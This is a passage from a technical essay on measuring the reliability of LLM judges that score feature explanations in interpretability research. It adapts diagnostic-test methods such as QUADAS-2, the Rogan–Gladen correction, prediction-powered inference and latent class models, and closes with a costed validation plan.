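| Design flaw | Lijmer's group | Rutjes's group |
|---|---|---|
| Separate or healthy controls | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) |
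| Different reference tests for different results | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) |
| Some patients without a reference test | 1.0 (0.8–1.3) | 1.1 (0.7–1.7) |
| Test included in the reference standard | Not studied | 1.4 (0.7–2.8) |
| No blinding | 1.3 (1.0–1.9) | 1.1 (0.8–1.6) |
| Threshold chosen afterwards | Not studied | 1.3 (0.8–1.9) |

The values near 1 for patients without a reference test don't show that leaving them out is harmless because, as Pavlou and colleagues point out, the DOR can stay the same if sensitivity rises and specificity falls. In the example of the 10,000 passages, the DOR is 97 both before and after the correction.

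### QUADAS and STARD

Medical researchers use two checklists to deal with these problems. QUADAS-2 helps readers judge the risk of bias from a study's patient selection, test, reference standard, and patient flow, and whether the results apply to their own patients. STARD lists what researchers should report. *Reference Values for the Six-Minute Walk Test in Healthy Children and Adolescents* takes its questions from STARD, including how much data is missing, how many evaluators there were and how they trained, how many true and false positives and negatives there were, and whether the evaluators were blinded.

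Many medical studies do badly on these questions. *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases* found that only 120 of 308 studies had a low risk of bias in every domain. None of the studies in the Lyme disease review did.

Feature scoring has no equivalent checklist in common use, but the questions in QUADAS-2 are easy to adapt. The table applies them to the detection test of Paulo and colleagues.

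| Question | Answer | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Do the active passages cover the full range? | Yes, ten from each tenth of the distribution | Low |
| Do the inactive passages include enough near misses? | Probably not, since all 100 are random | High |
| Does the judge answer without knowing the activations? | Yes, the passages are shuffled and unmarked | Low |
| Did the researchers avoid choosing a threshold afterwards? | Yes, the judge answers 1 or 0 | Low |
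| Is the reference standard accurate? | Yes, it comes from the network itself | Low |
| Does every passage get the same reference test? | Yes | Low |

This result is good by medical standards but has one serious weakness, which Paulo and colleagues acknowledge. They also plot accuracy separately for inactive passages and for each level of activation, which is much more informative than an average.

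Two smaller problems affect the judge's task. The network processes text in batches of 256 tokens, but the pipeline is designed around passages of 32, so a feature may respond to earlier text that the judge can't see. The detection prompt also tells the judge to answer 1 "if the sentence is correctly labeled", although the passages have no labels. This instruction seems to come from the fuzzing prompt. The worked examples in the prompt make the task clear, but the wording could still cause some judge errors.

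Reviewers using QUADAS-2 also check what happened to unclear results. In a review of heart scans, excluding unclear images, or counting them all as positive or all as negative, gave an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99, while counting them as errors gave 0.93. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* drops any answer from the judge that the code can't read. If a judge gave 32 readable answers to 40 questions and 28 were correct, dropping the other eight would give an accuracy of 0.88, while counting them as wrong would give 0.70.

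Whole features can also drop out. In the same study, generated text led to far more refusals than ordinary text, especially for the rarest quarter of features. The researchers could score 128 features in that quarter using ordinary text, but only 97 of those using generated text. They compared the two methods only on features with both scores, which is fair but gives little information about the features that dropped out.

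### An exact reference standard and an uncertain reading

An important difference from medicine is that a feature's activation can be measured exactly, while medical reference standards make mistakes. One study of chest scans for COVID-19 used a single PCR test as its reference, and the paper acknowledged that the test's false negatives may have made the scans look less specific than they were. Researchers studying features still have to decide how strong an activation must be to count as active, but they can then apply that rule to every passage.

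Judging whether a passage fits a feature explanation is much less certain than reading a blood test. A laboratory can define a positive result in advance, but whether a passage fits "competitive business situations" is often a matter of opinion. If the judge says a passage fits and the feature is inactive on it, the activation shows that the judge's answer was wrong, but not whether the explanation was too broad or the judge misread it.

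Even the number of near misses depends on how strict the reader is. If a strict reader counts 0.5% of text as near misses and a generous one counts 2%, the chance that 20 random passages contain none is 90% by the first count and 67% by the second.

The source of an error can be hard to find. Tian and colleagues found eight features that scored above 0.9 on automated interpretability but were never active on generated text that resembled their examples. This suggests that the explanations were too broad, but for three of the eight, the problem may have been that the generated passages began with the words meant to activate the feature, without the text that normally comes before them.

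They also looked at eight features with the opposite pattern, which were active on at least 80% of similar text but scored 0.6 or lower. Most seemed interpretable when people inspected them. The low scores could be due to poor explanations or to a judge that misread good ones. The activations can't show which, so researchers need to know how a careful reader would apply each explanation to the same passages.

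## Correcting a judge with a small set of checked labels

People can't carefully read every passage in a test, but they can label a small sample by deciding whether each passage fits the explanation, with a codebook for borderline cases. Researchers compute the judge's sensitivity and specificity against these labels, not against the feature's activations. This comparison shows how often the judge misreads explanations, and researchers can use it to adjust the rest of the judge's labels.

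### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Suppose a judge says that 3% of passages fit an explanation. Let θ be the share that really fits, Se the judge's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The judge's share, p, combines the fitting passages that it accepts with the non-fitting ones that it accepts by mistake:

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

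θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

If the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.98, θ is 0.01/0.88, or about 1.1%. The table applies these rates to 10,000 passages.

| | Passage fits | Passage doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says yes | 102 | 198 |
| Judge says no | 11 | 9,689 |

About two thirds of the judge's "yes" labels are wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates small shares and understates large ones. This judge overstates shares below about 17%, and few explanations of rare features fit that much text.

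The corrected share depends heavily on the specificity. It would be zero if the specificity were 0.97, and 2.2% if it were 0.99. If researchers estimate the specificity from 1,000 non-fitting passages, the 95% interval for the corrected share runs from about 0.2% to 2.1%, however many passages the judge labels. They would need about 24,000 non-fitting passages to reduce the margin of error to 0.2 percentage points.

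The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts fitting and non-fitting passages equally often. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies any error in the other numbers.

### How judge errors change an explanation's score

Researchers know which passages activate the feature, so they can correct the judge's share of "yes" labels separately for active and inactive passages. If the judge's error rates are the same in both groups, the effect on balanced accuracy is simple:

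observed balanced accuracy − ½ = J × (correct balanced accuracy − ½)

Errors of this kind pull every score toward 0.5. Suppose the test set for the "stop" feature has 100 active passages and 100 inactive ones that use the word in other contexts. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" fits 95 of the active passages and none of the inactive ones, so a careful reader would give it a balanced accuracy of 0.975. The judge above, with a J of 0.88, would give it 0.918.

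Errors can also raise a bad explanation's score if they correlate with the feature's activity. "The word 'stop'" fits all 200 passages, so its balanced accuracy should be 0.5. Suppose the judge treats the explanation as referring only to the verb and rejects 30 inactive passages about bus stops. It still accepts every active passage, because "stop" is always a verb after "don't". The score rises to 0.65, and the gap between the two explanations shrinks from 0.475 to 0.268.

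One pair of error rates for the whole test can't correct this, because the judge makes its mistakes only on inactive passages. People therefore need to check labels from both active and inactive passages.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the judge's average mistake directly, without using its error rates. Suppose the judge accepts 3.0% of a large collection. People check a random sample of 1,000 passages from it and accept 12, while the judge accepts 31 of them. The judge's share is 1.9 percentage points too high in the sample, so the corrected share for the collection is 3.0 − 1.9 = 1.1%.

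A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

estimate = people's share in the sample + λ × (judge's share in the collection − judge's share in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's labels. The best value depends on how closely the judge's labels follow people's, and is about 0.34 here.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for these methods. The table applies them to the judge above, assuming 1,000 checked passages and an unlimited number of judge labels. The last row uses the standard formula for a stratified sample.

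| Method | Approximate 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.01 |
| PPI | ±0.89 |
| People's labels alone | ±0.66 |
| PPI++ | ±0.55 |
| People check 300 "yes" and 700 "no" labels, with weights | ±0.29 |

For this rare explanation, Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI are less precise than using the human labels alone. The judge is much more useful for choosing which passages people should read. The passages it labels "yes" make up only 3% of the collection but include 90% of the fitting passages, so it is worth checking a large share of them and then weighting the results. The margin of error for this design is rough, though, because we would expect fewer than one missed passage among the 700 "no" labels.

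PPI also requires the checked passages to be a random sample of the collection, or to be weighted to correct for how they were chosen. If people instead checked a set in which half the passages fit, the judge would accept 46% of that set, four points too few. PPI would then add four points to the 3% and report 7%, when the true share is 1.1%. Rogan–Gladen would still give the right answer, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found the same in simulations, where their correction was the only one compared that stayed unbiased when the share of correct answers differed between the checked set and the test set.

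Before they see the results, researchers also need to decide how to choose which passages to check. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work that applies PPI to AI evaluation assumes a fixed sampling scheme, though newer versions allow the choice of what to label to depend on earlier labels. A team that checks extra passages whenever a score looks surprising would need one of those versions.

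### Results with real judges

Both groups tested their corrections on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The task was to estimate how often one chatbot wins.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and corrected it with human votes on 10% of the comparisons. For six chatbots, their 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time and were 0.18 to 0.27 wide. They also give an example in which about 200 checked labels make the interval narrower than 0.1. But the corrected share there is exactly zero, so the lower half of the interval falls below zero and is cut off. With the same judge and a corrected share of one third, their variance formula gives an interval about 0.21 wide.

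Chen, Lu and colleagues compared the methods on three pairs of chatbots, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They also used 10% of the votes, or about 41 to 49 labels per pair.

| Method | Average width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0.27–0.30 |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |

In some cases, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true win rate, so a correction was necessary. But the judges seem to have added little to the human votes. The usual formula for a proportion gives an interval of about 0.24 to 0.26 from the human votes alone. The judges' J was low, between 0.14 and 0.46, probably because people's preferences between good answers are hard to predict.

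Lee, Zeng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by calculating when a corrected judge gives a better estimate than the same number of human labels alone. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.854, and even then the judge helps only when the true share is near one half. None of their seven judges met the condition on Chatbot Arena, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. Judges of feature explanations may do better, since deciding whether a passage contains a particular word is fairly easy.

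### Sharing one correction between dictionaries

The Rogan–Gladen correction can save a lot of labelling if researchers measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the resulting estimates can be badly wrong when one system's answers are harder for the judge to assess than another's.

In one test, Mistral Large judged the answers that two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

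| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++, separate for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the wrong answer look more certain. Separate corrections correctly showed which model was ahead but exaggerated its lead. In mathematics, where the two models were practically tied, the judge's J was 0.40 for one and 0.52 for the other, a difference that could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats a difference in J as a warning sign, but doesn't treat the absence of a clear difference as proof that sharing a correction is safe.

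The same could happen with dictionaries. Suppose two dictionaries have equally good explanations, each with a true balanced accuracy of 0.90, but the judge misreads the second dictionary's explanations more often because their wording is vaguer. If J is 0.88 for the first dictionary and 0.78 for the second, their observed scores are 0.852 and 0.812. Correcting both with a J of 0.88 gives 0.900 and 0.855, which widens the false gap from 0.040 to 0.045.

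No published work seems to have measured how a judge's error rates vary between kinds of features. A judge will probably make fewer mistakes with "the word 'vegetables'" than with "competitive business situations", and will probably reject random text more reliably than near misses. Even if a feature's frequency does not affect the judge's accuracy, it changes how much each mistake matters. An error of half a percentage point in the specificity hardly changes the estimated share for an explanation that fits 10% of text, but it is five times the true share for one that fits 0.1%.

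A single correction is therefore reasonable only for a group of similar features and passages. Researchers could start by separating explanations of single words from explanations of broader concepts, and rare features from common ones. They could then merge groups where the judge's error rates are close.

Within each group, people should check a few passages for each of many features, because a judge that misreads an explanation on one passage will probably misread it on others. If errors on the same feature have a correlation of 0.1, then 20 labels for each of ten features provide about as much information as 69 independent labels.

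*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem well. A language model judged whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar, and the researchers corrected its results with Rogan–Gladen. They computed intervals by repeatedly resampling both whole papers and the judge's error rates. The judge had rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so its specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.91 to 0.99. A study of feature explanations would resample whole features instead of papers. The checked pairs included none in which both comments came from human reviews, and the researchers acknowledge that applying the same error rates to those pairs is "a plausible but untested assumption".

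### Estimating errors without reference labels

Latent class models are designed to estimate the judges' error rates from their labels alone. They treat the correct label as unknown and fit the error rates that best explain the pattern of agreement among the judges.

The Hui–Walter model, which comes from research on diagnostic tests, needs at least two tests and two populations. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists its three assumptions: the disease is more common in one population than in the other, each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both, and the tests make their errors independently once the true disease status is fixed. The chance that both tests are positive in a population where the share θ has the disease is then

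Se₁ × Se₂ × θ + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − θ)

Two tests have four possible combinations of results, and the frequencies of those combinations sum to one, so each population provides three independent numbers. Two populations provide six, just enough to estimate the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the share of each population that is truly positive. With three tests, one population is enough, according to a rule in *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*.

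For explanations, the tests could be two judges, and the populations could be random text and passages that share a keyword with the explanation. But the keyword passages would include many near misses, which are harder to reject, so the judges' specificity would probably be lower on them than on random text.

The method also needs a lot of data. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, which plans a trial of a tuberculosis test for cattle, finds that 50,000 samples would be enough to estimate a sensitivity of 70% to within about 5 points and a specificity of 99.9% to within about 0.4 points. Judges can label 50,000 passages cheaply, but if an explanation fits 0.1% of text, an error of 0.4 points is four times the true share.

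The Dawid–Skene model does something similar for several raters. It can start with the majority vote, estimate each rater's error rates from it, use those rates to recalculate how likely each passage is to fit, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. It assumes every passage belongs to one of a fixed set of classes. *AGORA* (2026) points out that the model is wrong when the underlying quality is continuous, and that more data won't fix this. This could matter for vague explanations, which a passage can partly fit.

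The most serious problem for both models is shared errors. In the extreme case, two judges give identical labels and accept the same 3% of passages. Either model would estimate that both judges make no errors and that 3% of passages fit, when the true share is 1.1%.

Real judges share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this by having judges choose the better of two answers. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would give the same precision is

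n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The errors of ten judges based on five open models had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4. Using judges from different companies didn't help much, as the average correlation was 0.42 between judges from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. The formula describes the precision of an average error rate, not the accuracy of a vote, and the vote of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93% of the time.

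Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found even less independence when judges decided whether one sentence follows from another. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Some of these items may have had no clear answer, since the reference was the majority vote of 100 people who often disagreed. However, differences in item difficulty explained little of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. Dawid–Skene and weighted voting closed at most 11% of that gap.

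Researchers can add terms for shared errors to the statistical model. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* does this for two blood tests that measure the same biological process, and *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) does it for language model judges. Researchers must then estimate more unknowns from the same labels, so collecting a few hundred reference labels seems a better use of effort.

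| Method | Main assumption | Effect of shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | The judge has the same error rates on the checked set and the full set | Mistakes that people and the judge both make stay in the result |
| PPI and PPI++ | The checked passages are a random or properly weighted sample | The same |
| Hui–Walter | The judges make independent errors, with the same error rates in both populations | The judges look more accurate than they are |
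| Dawid–Skene | The judges make independent errors, and each passage belongs to a fixed class | The same |

Reference labels don't correct mistakes that the labelers share with the judge. If the people checking the example judge also made half of its 198 false-positive mistakes, the corrected share would be about 2.1% instead of 1.1%. Shared mistakes could easily occur if the checkers saw the judge's answers first, or if another language model produced the reference labels.

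### Cheaper labels from crowd workers

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used reference labels from people to compare explanations of neurons in image models. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw an explanation and 15 images, and selected the images that contained the concept. The researchers then computed the correlation between these labels and the neuron's activations. This was expensive because most images provide little information about a rare concept and the workers' error rate was about 13%.

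To deal with rare concepts, the researchers used importance sampling. They showed people more of the images likely to affect the correlation, based on the neuron's activation and estimates from SigLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. They then weighted the results to correct for the unequal sampling. This method needed about one-thirtieth as many labels as random sampling to reach the same accuracy. Choosing images by activation alone was less effective but still much better than random sampling, and it would be easy to do with text.

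To deal with errors, they combined ratings using Bayes' rule. Suppose each worker is wrong 13% of the time, independently of the others, and two workers say that an image fits. If half of all images fit, the probability that this one does is

0.5 × 0.87² / (0.5 × 0.87² + 0.5 × 0.13²) = 0.98

If only 1% of images fit, the probability is 0.31, although a majority vote would give a clear "yes" in both cases. Using SigLIP's estimate as the starting probability for each image cut the number of ratings needed about fivefold. The paper's abstract reports smaller savings, about 13-fold for sampling and 3-fold for combining ratings.

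The full study covered 200 neurons and five explanation methods. It cost $720, compared with an estimated $108,000 without these techniques. The best method had an average correlation of only about 0.2, and recent methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones. The methods ranked in much the same order in the human results as in the automated scores.

Using SigLIP's estimates is a weakness because the winning method also used SigLIP to write its explanations. When the researchers combined ratings without those estimates, the same method still came first, but its lead over the runner-up in one network fell from 0.052 to 0.028, about the size of the uncertainty. The same problem would arise if a team used a judge's labels as starting probabilities for people's ratings and then used those ratings to evaluate the judge.

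### Scoring without explanations

Paulo and Belrose avoid the question of how to read an explanation by not using one. In their main test, intruder detection, a person or language model sees four passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. The four active passages come from the same tenth of the activation range, and the intruder activates some other feature. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

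The two researchers did the task themselves for 56 features from SAEs trained on a small language model, SmolLM2. Their average accuracy was 65%. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with theirs but tended to be lower.

| Score, from a language model | Correlation with people's intruder detection |
|---|---|
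| Intruder detection | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing (F1) | 0.69 |
| Detection (F1) | 0.50 |
| Example embedding | 0.48 |

Example embedding is a test that takes less compute. It uses a model with 22 million parameters to check whether active passages are closer in meaning to each other than to inactive passages. Its scores were mostly close to chance, perhaps because the model represents the whole passage and gives little weight to the active token.

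Intruder detection measures whether a feature's examples have something recognisable in common. The explainer's mistakes therefore don't affect the score, and a feature that is easy to recognise but hard to put into words can still score well. But intruder detection can't show whether a published explanation is right, which people need to know when they search for features or choose one for steering. The feature that responds to "coff" would probably score well on passages about coffee, and nobody would learn that it also responds to "coffin". Single-word features would also score well, including those from random networks.

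The intruder also has random tokens marked, as many as the active passages have on average, rounded down. A judge might be able to use this as a clue, as in fuzzing.

Intruder detection is most useful alongside detection. If a feature scores well on intruder detection but badly on detection, its examples have a clear pattern, so the problem is probably in the explanation or in how the judge reads it. Researchers can then use checked labels to find out which.

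### A validation sequence for comparing two dictionaries

Suppose a team wants to compare how well two dictionaries' explanations predict activations, using detection on 1,000 features from each. The figures below assume that scoring costs about $6 per 1,000 features, based on Paulo and colleagues' estimate for Llama 70B, and that a person takes 30 seconds to check each label. They don't include writing the explanations.

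| Step | What the team does | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chooses the score and the smallest gap that matters, and writes rules for borderline passages | A day for two people |
| 2 | Builds test sets with the full range of activations, random inactive passages and near misses, and runs explanation-free rules on them | Computing time only |
| 3 | Scores 200 features per dictionary with real and shuffled explanations | $5 |
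| 4 | Scores 1,000 features from each dictionary and from two random baselines | $24, plus training the baselines |
| 5 | Repeats the scoring with four new draws of passages, and trains each dictionary at least twice more | $48, plus the training |
| 6 | Has two people independently check 600 of the judge's labels per dictionary, half from active passages and half from inactive ones | 20 hours of reading |
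| 7 | Corrects each dictionary's score separately, and resamples features to get an interval for the gap | Computing time only |
| 8 | Runs intruder detection on 200 features per dictionary | A few dollars |

Following the steps in this order lets the team stop early. If a simple rule beats the judge in step 2 or 3, or shuffled explanations score well, the test set needs repair before the team runs more scoring. If the gap changes sign between training runs in step 5, checking labels won't settle the comparison.

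Step 6 determines how small a gap the team can detect after correcting for judge errors. If the judge is wrong on about 10% of passages, the corrected gap has a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points with 600 checked labels per dictionary, even when the labels come from many different features. Chanin's threshold for a reliable difference between two SAEBench scores was 1.6 points. Matching that would take about 3,000 checked labels per dictionary, or 100 hours of reading.
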